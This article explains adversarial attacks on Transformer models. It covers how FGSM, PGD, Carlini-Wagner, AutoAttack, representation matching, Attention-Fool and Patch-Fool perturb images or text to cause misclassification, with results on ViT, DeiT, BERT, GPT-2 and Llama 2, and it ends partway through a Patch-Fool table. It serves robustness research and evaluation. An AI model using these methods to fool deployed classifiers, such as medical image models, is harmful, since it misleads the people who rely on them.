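# Adversarial attacks on language and vision Transformers

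## What an adversarial example is and how Transformers read text and images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. The alteration is called a perturbation and is usually small. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in older kinds of classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial examples also affect Transformers, the family of neural networks behind today's chatbots and much of image recognition.

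Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) give the best-known image example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took randomly chosen photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that the difference is hard to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich". AlexNet is a convolutional network, an older type of image model that processes images with small local filters, but vision Transformers have the same weakness. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) produced adversarial examples for the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 by adjusting an image to raise the score of a chosen class.

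Changing a single character of text can also change a Transformer's output. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked a system in which a spelling corrector processed text before it reached BERT, a text Transformer from Google. They took the favourable film review "It's a charming and often affecting journey" and replaced one letter with a space, turning "charming" into "ch rming". The corrector changed this to "cold running", and BERT no longer rated the review as positive.

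### From input to prediction

A Transformer works on vectors of numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Each token has its own row in a table, called its embedding. In the paper's base model, an embedding is 512 numbers, learned during training along with the rest of the network. The model adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, because otherwise word order would make no difference.

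The lookup discards the letters. Changing one letter selects one or more different rows of the table, which may be very different from the original ones, and a token can't be changed by a small amount such as one per cent. The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokeniser then split that word into "juic" and "y".

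Images take a smoother path. The vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into square image patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, that makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix $E$ multiplies this list of values and yields the patch's embedding, a linear projection. The model puts one extra token with a learned embedding, the classification token, at the front and adds position embeddings:

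$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Because the projection is linear, a change $\delta$ to the values of a patch moves its embedding by exactly $\delta E$, so a tiny change in the pixels moves the embedding only slightly. An attacker can therefore adjust an image gradually in a direction that helps the attack, while an attacker on text has to choose among discrete edits.

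After the embeddings, the two kinds of Transformer work in much the same way. Their central operation is self-attention, by which each token takes a weighted average of information from all tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries of all tokens stacked in a matrix $Q$, the keys in $K$ and the values in $V$, Vaswani and colleagues define

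$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. For a single token $i$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one. If the query of "journey" matches the key of "charming" well, their dot product is large, and much of the value of "charming" enters the new vector for "journey". The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors, which could push nearly all the weight onto one token. A layer runs several of these averages in parallel and then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. ViT-B/16 has twelve such layers.

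One layer of self-attention connects every image patch with every other, so a change in one corner can affect how the model processes the whole image. A convolutional network needs several layers to connect opposite corners. In text Transformers that generate output one token at a time, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

Attention weights describe how information mixes inside the model, but they are not enough to tell which word determined its answer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers substituted very different weights and got virtually the same prediction.

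A vision Transformer uses the final vector of the classification token to compute one raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits: logits of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise a class's logit rather than its probability to see what the class responds to, since a high probability may only mean that the other logits are low.

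The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class $y$. The loss is 0.31 when that probability is 73% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. Many attacks instead try to lower the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. When the margin is below zero, the model predicts a wrong class.

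### The definition, and what falls outside it

Suppose a classifier $h$ gives the correct answer $y$ for an input $x$. In the definition of Guo and colleagues, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ such that

$$h(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

and a typical person would not misclassify $x'$. Here $\rho$ is some measure of distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the limit on the perturbation.

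The condition about the person matters because a small change to the text can change the correct answer. Inserting "not" into a review changes only one token, but it can reverse the meaning, and a model that then changes its answer is right. An attack program cannot ask a person at every step, so it uses the distance limit as an imperfect substitute for human judgement. In one successful attack that Guo and colleagues print, "market" became "index" and "computers" became "consumers" in a news story about the number of personal computers in the world. A classifier built on the language model GPT-2 had labelled the original as science with 76% probability, and it labelled the new version as business with 98%. It is uncertain whether this attack meets the condition, since a story about "personal consumers" does sound more like business and a reader might hesitate too.

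A model is robust at $x$ if no adversarial example exists within the budget. For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues require the model to give the same answer for every sentence within $k$ character edits of the original. By their formula, a film-review sentence of about 106 characters, the average length in their test set, has up to about 12,000 variants one edit away, and the number grows exponentially with $k$.

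An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "ostrich". (*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls them "error-generic" and "error-specific".) With only two classes, as in the film reviews, the distinction disappears. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem as a search for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the model answer with the chosen class $l$:

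$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l,\;\; x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the result a valid image. Later work, such as *TESSER* (2025), which develops attacks on vision Transformers, more often fixes the perturbation budget and looks for any perturbation within it that causes an error. Prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developer has forbidden are also called adversarial attacks, but their purpose is to get around safety rules rather than to cause a misclassification.

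The idea dates from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy and colleagues found that image networks could also be fooled the same year, and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

Random noise does far less damage than a crafted perturbation of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes crafted perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues had already compared the two on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Crafted perturbations with an average size of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made both networks wrong on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and even noise of size 1, which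 made the digits hardly readable, left 51% of the answers correct. Noise does less damage because the effects of random changes to many pixels largely cancel out in the logits, while an attacker picks changes whose effects add up.

Natural corruption, such as blur, differs from an adversarial example because nobody chose it to defeat a particular model. Good results on blurred images are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand adversarial ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial training" for training on images with common corruptions, although in most papers the term means training on examples crafted against the model.

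### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write the perturbation as $\delta = x' - x$, a list with one entry for each colour value in the image. Three distances are in common use:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_0$ is the number of entries that change at all.

They can rank the same perturbations very differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with each value between 0 and 1 the arithmetic comes out like this:

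| Perturbation | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 150,528 |
| One 16 × 16 image patch goes from black to white | 1 | 27.7 | 768 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |

The single white pixel is the smallest change by $L_2$ and $L_0$, but the largest possible by $L_\infty$. An $L_\infty$ budget therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole image, while an $L_0$ budget suits strong changes in a few places. Some papers count changed pixels rather than colour values for $L_0$, which would make the last entry 1.

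Papers also write $\varepsilon$ in different units. *Protego* (2025), a study of detecting attacks on vision Transformers, lists budgets from 1/256 to 32/256, while other papers give decimals. An ordinary image file divides the range of each colour value into 255 steps, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is about two and a half steps.

Text has no pixel values to subtract, and its closest equivalent to $L_0$ is the number of changed words. For changes to characters, the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Hello" is one edit from "Helo" and two from "Haloo".

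### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and colleagues used these three headings in 2013. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that take an image and a text prompt together. Its attacker wants to make the answer worse in any way, knows all of the model's weights, and may change only the image, with each pixel value changing by at most $\varepsilon$.

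An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only query the model or must rely on another one. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, describes white-box attacks as powerful but less realistic against deployed systems. That is fair for a model behind a company's interface, but less so for one whose weights anyone can download. A query reveals more when the system returns a score for every class than when it returns only the label.

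An attacker without the weights can build adversarial examples on a model of their own, the surrogate, and try them on the target. An example transfers if it fools a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested two digit networks, examples built on one caused errors on 6.6% of images in the other, and the rate in the opposite direction was 20.3%. Guo and colleagues had much more success with text. They built examples on GPT-2 and tried them on a BERT model that sorts news stories into four categories, which reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 8.8%. A white-box attack, using BERT's own gradients, reduced it to 2.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates how well transfer works, because the transfer attack could try up to 1,000 candidates per story, against 100 for the white-box attack, and used BERT's answers to decide when to stop.

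### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. On the same test inputs the three fit together:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

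An attack's success rate can mislead without the model's clean accuracy. An attack that succeeds half the time leaves a model with 90% clean accuracy at 45% robust accuracy, and a model with 60% clean accuracy at 30%. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.4% on film reviews, but their attack succeeded every time, after 1.5 character edits on average, so BERT's robust accuracy was zero. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a larger language model from 2023.

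Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested a ViT-B/16 that had not been trained against attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its clean accuracy was 75.7%. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, its robust accuracy was 39.8% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, 5.4% at 0.003 and 0.0% at 0.01. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, too fine for an ordinary image file to store. Five years later, Mondal and Jagtap still describe Transformers as potentially "highly brittle under small perturbations".

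Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. At the budget of 0.003, Shao and colleagues measured 5.4% for the same model with AutoAttack but 14.6% with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that improves the perturbation step by step. The second figure is higher because projected gradient descent is the weaker attack and missed errors that AutoAttack found. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget.

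## Gradient attacks that change every pixel slightly

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$. The gradient has one entry per colour value, so 150,528 entries for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as colour value $i$ rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

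### A single step

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which gives

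$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

and an expected rise in the loss of $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Even a pixel with very little influence moves by the full $\varepsilon$, because under this budget moving it costs nothing. An $L_2$ budget would make the best step proportional to the gradient itself, so weak pixels would hardly move.

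For a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ the expansion is exact, and the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Take 150,528 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file:

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the score is the margin between two classes, a shift of 5.9 logits lowers the correct class's probability from 95% to 5%. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, and all weights have an absolute value of 0.01, the typical shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times smaller, or about 0.015 logits.

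Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the gradient's sign gives the exact worst-case perturbation. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. This is a large change to each pixel, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

In a deep network, the linear approximation behind FGSM holds only near the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in piecewise-linear networks, the FGSM direction crosses significantly more boundaries between linear pieces than a random direction does. The gradient at the starting point can therefore become inaccurate before the step ends, which is why a single step often falls short. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood,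 Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021), vision Transformers still classified 23% to 30% of ImageNet images correctly after FGSM, but none after multi-step attacks with the same perturbation budget.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. Under an $L_\infty$ budget it works like this:

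1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original goes back to the nearest limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

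As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

With a budget of 4, a pixel whose original brightness is 100 out of 255 can move between 96 and 104. If it starts at 102, the step is 1 and the gradient is positive three times, it moves to 103, then to 104, and then stays there because 105 is outside the budget. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel goes back to 103. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

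The loss has many local maxima within the budget, so a gradient-based search could easily end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A stronger set of attacks later lowered the network's reported robust accuracy only from 47.0% to 44.0%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for $L_\infty$ budgets.

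PGD can fail when its settings are poor. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, ran at most ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. Without a random start, a pixel value can reach the budget's limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps. Such a run may miss adversarial examples that a larger step would find. More steps do not always help, since the loss often levels off early.

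### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for an error inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the older problem of finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class $t$. In its $L_2$ version, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

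where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The second term pushes the logit of the target class up until it leads all others by $\kappa$. Beyond that point $f$ is constant, and only the first term still acts, which shrinks the perturbation. With $\kappa = 0$ the search settles just across the boundary between the classes. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident error at the price of a larger change.

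The constant $c$ sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the changes small. On a digit-classification network, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and optimise $w_i$ instead.

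Carlini and Wagner's most useful finding for later attacks was that a margin computed from logits makes a better $f$ than the same margin computed from probabilities. They compared seven formulas for $f$ on handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes. The logit margin succeeded every time, while the probability margin succeeded in only 44% of cases. When a network is very confident, small changes in the image hardly affect its probabilities, so their gradient gives the search little guidance, but the logits still change. The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

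Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow. When they compared formulas for it, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image, although they note that far fewer steps usually give nearly as good a result. The perturbations can also be so small that rounding pixels to whole brightness levels undoes them, and the attack then needs a further search over rounded values. Because the attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbations, it may succeed on nearly every image of every model, so models have to be compared by how large the perturbations are. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared models this way, but with ten values of $c$ and ten steps for each, so their perturbations may be much larger than the smallest possible.

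### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The paper's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole budget, and checks progress at set times that get closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled while the step size stayed the same. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

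The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

When the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the probabilities $p_i$ of the wrong classes are almost zero, and so is every term of the sum. Suppose a model gives logits of 12, 11 and 2. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the runner-up's probability falls to about $e^{-1000}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient vanishes and PGD stops moving, although the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) instead:

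$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the example it is $-(12-11)/(12-2) = -0.1$, with or without the factor of 1,000. It becomes positive when the model makes an error. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a two-class model.

Of the two remedies, the new loss made the bigger difference. Across 43 networks built to withstand $L_\infty$ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the fixed-step PGD variant that was most often the strongest, using cross-entropy. It was 54.0% under APGD with the same loss and 48.5% under APGD with DLR. The problem with cross-entropy persists. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a small convolutional network on which PGD and APGD with cross-entropy failed on some images even with an unlimited budget, which lets an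 attacker replace the whole picture.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

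Combining the attacks matters because each one sometimes fails badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.5%, while the DLR version left 0.0%. On another, FAB caused no errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. The combination gave a lower robust accuracy than developers had reported for 48 of 49 defended models, which helped make it a common test standard.

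AutoAttack needs no tuning, but it takes so much compute that researchers sometimes run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. An error of that size matters little when ranking models that differ by several points, but it matters when they differ by less than one.

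### How the gradient reaches the pixels of a vision Transformer

These attacks need only the derivative of a loss with respect to the pixels, which can be computed for a vision Transformer because every operation in it is differentiable. The model maps an image patch $x_j$ to the embedding $x_jE$. Backpropagation gives the gradient $g_j$ for that embedding, and multiplying it by $E^T$ gives the gradient for the patch's 768 colour values, $g_jE^T$. The position embeddings are constants added to $x_jE$, so they leave the gradient unchanged.

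Self-attention is less simple, because a change in one token affects both what it contributes and how much weight it gets. The output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Write $s_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ for the score behind the weight $a_{ij}$. A small change then moves the output by

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j + \sum_j a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)\,ds_{ij}$$

The first sum is the path through the values, where a change in token $j$ affects the output in proportion to the attention that token gets. The second sum is the path through the attention weights, where a higher score for token $j$ pulls the output towards $v_j$.

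The gradient through the second path can nearly vanish. If one token gets all the weight, then $v_j - o_i$ is zero for that token and $a_{ij}$ is zero for the rest. If all 197 tokens share the weight equally, each term carries a factor of only 1/197. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the gradient through the softmax vanishes in both extremes, and their bound on it is highest when two tokens have half the weight each. An attack can still proceed because the gradient also flows through the values, and because each layer adds its output to its input, which lets part of the gradient bypass attention. Mahmood and colleagues checked for hidden gradients with an attack designed to get around them, and it did less damage than ordinary PGD.

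The sensitivity of self-attention also depends on the number of tokens. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that, for tokens of limited size, it grows at most with the square root of that number. The paper measured growth closer to the fourth root on ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2, but also constructed inputs that reached the square root. Four times as many tokens would multiply sensitivity by about 1.4 in the ordinary case and by 2 in the worst. These results apply to a single attention layer, and the rest of the network can amplify or dampen that layer's response.

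### Matching the representation of another image

The loss need not involve a class at all. Before its final layer, a vision Transformer has turned the image into a vector $f(x)$, its representation, and the classifier on top is often a small addition to a large pretrained model. An attacker can pick a second image $x_{\text{tg}}$ and alter the first until the two representations agree, by minimising

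$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_{\text{tg}})\|^2$$

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, did this with medical images. Their algorithm is a form of PGD that repeatedly takes a step down the gradient of this distance and then resets any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$. It uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, and took about 1,500 to 8,000 steps, depending on the step size.

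Shams and colleagues ran most of their tests on MIL-VT, a vision Transformer for photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it on 70% of APTOS2019, which has five grades of diabetic eye disease, and 70% of RFMiD2020, which separates normal from diseased eyes. They then drew images at random from the test portion of each dataset and paired each image with a target image that had a different label. They also attacked MedViT-L, which mixes convolutional and Transformer layers, on images of blood cells and skin lesions. The budgets were 0.02 and 0.10, or about 5 and 25 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

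| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Classified with the target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019, MIL-VT | 81.3% | 5.0–6.0% | 73.9–76.4% |
| RFMiD2020, MIL-VT | 87.2% | 26.0–27.0% | 73.0–74.0% |
| Blood cells, MedViT-L | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| Skin lesions, MedViT-L | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

The larger budget made almost no difference on the retinal images, so the smaller one was already enough. The actual changes were smaller than either budget allowed. The image quality reported for APTOS2019 corresponds to a typical change of about two brightness steps, which supports the claim that people would not notice it. For the blood cell images, the typical change is less than half a step, so saving them as ordinary image files could erase much of the perturbation.

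The MedViT-L results are harder to interpret than the MIL-VT results because their last two columns add up to more than 100% (103% for blood cells and 125% for skin lesions). An image cannot be classified with both its own label and a different one, so either the two rates come from different sets of images or some targets had the same label as the original.

"Matched" also slightly overstates the result, because the altered images' representations moved close to the target's but did not become identical to it. On APTOS2019, their average cosine similarity was 0.84 with the target's representation, where 1 means the same direction, and 0.34 with their own original ones. Shams and colleagues conclude that the representations are not semantically meaningful. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that someone who searches for such a pair can find images that look the same but have very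 different representations. It does not show that the representations of unaltered images are unrelated to disease, and the models' accuracy on unaltered images suggests that they are related.

The study also does not show that the attack is more damaging than PGD on the class loss, because it did not run that comparison. The attack's advantage is that it needs neither labels nor access to the final classifier, which matters when many products build on the same public model. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tests this situation on detectors of AI-generated images, giving the attacker the underlying vision Transformer but not the complete detector. One of its attacks runs PGD directly on the Transformer's output features. Against detectors built on DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, neither PGD nor the paper's own stronger attack succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper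 attributes this resistance to the stability of DINOv2's representations, but the models it compares also differ in design and training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

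## Attacks on a few image patches and on self-attention

The gradient attacks above spread a faint perturbation over the whole image. An attacker can instead change only one small region, called an adversarial patch, as strongly as pixel values allow. The patch is visible, but it can pass for a sticker or a sensor fault, and a person still recognises the rest of the picture.

Vision Transformers are a convenient target for this attacker because filling one image patch gives control of a whole token, which all the other tokens can attend to in every layer.

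### How one token can capture the attention

Suppose the altered token's attention score is higher than all the others by $s$, and the others are equal. Among 197 tokens, it then gets the weight

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 196}$$

A lead of 5.3 gives the altered token half of the attention, and a lead of 9.9 gives it 99%. If the altered token has the larger lead with every query, the attention outputs of all tokens become almost the same vector. Each token keeps its earlier content, which bypasses attention, but receives little information about the rest of the image.

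Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one key can attract all queries at once. If the queries lie close together and far from the keys, moving a single key towards the queries raises its score with nearly all of them. The team simulated an attacker who can change one token and wants 95% of queries to give it at least 99% of their attention. The change needed was smaller when the projection weights were larger, the vectors had more dimensions, or the average input was further from zero.

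Trained vision Transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-B, a model trained on ImageNet alone, the matrix that combines the query and key projections can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, on a natural image, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore maximises the scores before the softmax, where the gradient is stronger. Its adversarial patches, which covered 0.5% of the image, reduced the robust accuracy of ViT models on ImageNet to as low as 0%.

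### Patch-Fool

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an attack of this kind to compare vision Transformers with convolutional networks. The attacker has white-box access and may change one of an image's 196 patches by any amount, or up to four patches in some tests.

The attack first chooses the image patch. For each token $j$ in layer $l$, it adds up the attention that the token gets from all tokens $i$ in all heads $h$, which are the parallel attention averages within a layer:

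$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$$

It then picks the image patch $p$ with the highest total in layer 5. Tokens in later layers mix information from many image patches, so they are less useful for choosing a patch. On DeiT-B, the choice among the first six layers made little difference, with robust accuracies between 21.0% and 24.0%.

Next, the attack adjusts the pixels of this image patch to maximise

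$$J = L + \alpha\sum_l s_p^{(l)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term rewards changes that draw more attention to the altered image patch. However, a change that attracts attention may also make the model more confident in the correct class. Patch-Fool handles such conflicts with a method called PCGrad. Write $g$ for the gradient of $L$ and $u_l$ for the gradient of the attention term in layer $l$. If their dot product is negative, the attack replaces $u_l$ with

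$$u_l - \frac{g\cdot u_l}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

which removes the part of $u_l$ that points against $g$. If $g$ is $(1, 0)$ and $u_l$ is $(-1, 1)$, for example, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$. It still attracts attention, but no longer works against the misclassification. The attack takes 250 steps in all, with a step size that starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 5% every ten steps.

Fu and colleagues tested the official versions of DeiT and of ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, on 2,500 random ImageNet images. A ResNet has no attention to add up, so there the researchers attacked the image patch with the largest average pixel gradient.

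Patch-Fool reversed the usual robustness ranking of DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Under PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 53.7%, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50. When Patch-Fool attacked a single image patch, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy 16.31 points lower than ResNet-50, although its clean accuracy was 3.38 points higher.

This reversal also appears without the attention term. With cross-entropy alone, robust accuracy was 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, a gap at least as large as with the attention term. The gap was much smaller for bigger models, with 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152 under the same loss. Adding the attention term with PCGrad lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy only to 19.0%. Adding it without PCGrad made the attack far weaker and left DeiT-B at 63.5%.

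### When concentrated changes do more damage

Two variants of Patch-Fool show when the ranking reverses. Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of changed pixels. It learns a score for each pixel along with the perturbation and changes only the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Mild Patch-Fool instead limits the size of the changes within an image patch, by clipping them for an $L_\infty$ budget or scaling them down for an $L_2$ budget.

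| Allowed change | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet-50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels in one image patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 250 pixels in one image patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 250 pixels across 16 image patches | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 250 pixels anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |
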